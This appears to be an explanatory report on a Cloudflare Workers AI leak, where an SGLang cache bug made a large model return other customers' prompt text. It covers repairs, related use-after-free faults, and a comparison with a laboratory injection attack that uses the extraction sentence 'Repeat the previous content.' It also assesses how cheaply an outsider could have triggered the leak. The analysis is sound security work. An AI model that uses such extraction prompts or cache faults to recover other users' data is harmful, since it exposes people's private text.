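Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak late on September 8 through Cloudflare's bug bounty program. The next day, Cloudflare declared an incident and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC, corrected the configuration, installed a patched version of SGLang, and restored public access at 19:40.

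Cloudflare's status page entry for that day was titled "Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors" and did not mention exposed data, according to Digital Matters. The title was misleading, because the customers who received other people's text saw no error message (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*). Cloudflare published its full account almost seven weeks later, at the same time as the SGLang team published its own. Digital Matters and Cornelißen both note that Cloudflare's report does not say whether the company informed the affected customers.

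They also do not explain how Cloudflare arrived at the figure of 155. Because the bug depended on length, searching the request logs for prompts above 681,280 tokens would have been a natural first step, but it would not show whose text each response contained.

The number of victims could therefore be quite different from 155. If earlier requests averaged 20,000 tokens, the pages reserved for one 700,000-token prompt could have held leftover data from about 35 of them, though the model may not have put text from all of them into its answer. Several of the 155 responses may also have gone to the same customer, since Cloudflare mentions only a small number of recipients.

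### Repairs, and a related fault

Cloudflare enlarged the prefill cache to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window. It now compares the cache size with the window before each deployment. The patched SGLang rejects prompts that are too long before any data moves between machines. Cornelißen advises other operators to repeat the size check whenever they change the weights, their compression or the way they split the model across GPUs, because each can change how much memory is left.

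The SGLang team also found a related group of faults it calls "distributed use-after-free". Suppose Anna cancels her request while the prefill machine is still sending her cache. The decode machine releases her pages and gives them to Boris. The rest of Anna's cache then arrives and overwrites part of Boris's context, so the model may answer him from her text. This fault depends on timing and doesn't require an unusually long prompt. Here the prefill machine writes to pages that already belong to someone else, whereas in the Cloudflare leak the decode machine read pages that nobody had refilled.

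Default configurations of SGLang had been open to these faults since the 0.4 series in early 2025, though Cornelißen mentions no actual leak from them. The faults affect only servers that run prefill and decode on separate machines and use one of three transfer systems: Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. Version 0.5.21 protects the first two by default, and version 0.5.22, released on October 19, adds MORI. Some fixes came only in version 0.5.23. An operator can also have the decode machine verify a checksum, a short number computed from the cache, after each transfer. This check is off by default because it takes extra time, and it doesn't yet work with every type of model.

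In *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, extends explicit rejection to the engine's settings. Earlier versions sometimes changed or ignored settings they couldn't apply and continued with a warning. In the cases version 1.0 covers, the server refuses to start or rejects the request with an error code. LMSYS now treats any silent override as a bug. SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so a single wrong assumption about its behavior can affect many services.

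Cloudflare's repairs, as listed by Digital Matters, do not include erasing old pages. Erasure would have prevented this leak, since the unfilled pages would have contained only zeros. It might also be fairly quick. At the A100 memory bandwidth in Song and colleagues' estimate, overwriting the 10 GiB cache of a 32K-token prompt takes about 7 milliseconds. Their figure for computing the prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model comes to about 15 seconds. The erasure time is a rough estimate because erasure would compete with other requests for bandwidth. Erasure wouldn't stop late writes, which arrive after the server has prepared the page for its next owner.

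Separate salts would not have prevented the leak, because the server wasn't matching text when it assigned the pages. Encrypting stored caches would not have helped either, because the vectors in the GPU's memory were already decrypted.

### Compared with an injection attack

The Cloudflare incident shows that the kind of leak Luo and colleagues' injection attack produced in the laboratory can also happen in a commercial service, with real customers' data. The model was also much larger than any they tested. The weights of GLM-5.2 take up 705 GB at one byte each, so it has about 700 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 is presumably a similar size.

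However, the leak does not show how well an added instruction works. At Cloudflare, a sentence such as "Repeat the previous content." would have been lost with the rest of the overlong prompt. The model disclosed text without being asked to, perhaps by copying it or by answering someone else's request. The published accounts give no recovery rate, so we can't compare the leak with Luo and colleagues' scores.

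Anyone with an account could have triggered the fault, without access to the servers or the weights. At the listed price, each attempt would have cost a little under a dollar. The attacker could not choose whose text came back. The leaked data came from requests to the same model shortly before, so an attacker who knew when somebody was using it might have had a slightly better chance of getting that person's text. The attacker could not have picked the machine either. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes a load balancer that chooses the prefill and decode servers and tries to spread the work evenly.

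Cloudflare wrote in its report, as quoted by Digital Matters, "We found no evidence of deliberate exploitation." Cornelißen adds that the affected requests looked like normal use of long contexts. Neither account describes a prompt written to draw out another customer's text.

The ordinary appearance of the prompts is only weak evidence that nobody exploited the fault deliberately. Their wording had no effect, so someone who had noticed the fault could have exploited it by repeatedly sending any large code base. The small number of responses is more reassuring because it makes a long campaign unlikely, although a single response could still contain a password or a trade secret.

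### Other faults that open the way

The hardware fault in Wang and colleagues' *BlockJack* also made one request read another's cache, but the researchers had to induce it. At Cloudflare, a software bug did the same whenever a prompt was long enough. In both cases, the server's record of who owned which memory no longer matched what the memory contained, and the model's output reflected the mismatch.

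Unerased storage can also cause leaks without a model. In September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a flaw in its Containers service, which runs customers' programs, that could expose data that earlier programs had left on disk. Researchers at the company Accomplish had found the flaw. Someone who finds leftover files on a disk can read them directly, whereas a customer of Workers AI learned what the leftover vectors contained only because the model turned them back into words.

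A fault can also give an outsider control of the server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who used another flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's inference servers. On November 8, the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including some in the confidential mode meant to keep them private. An intruder with this access may be able to read prompts directly and would have little need to recover them from a cache.
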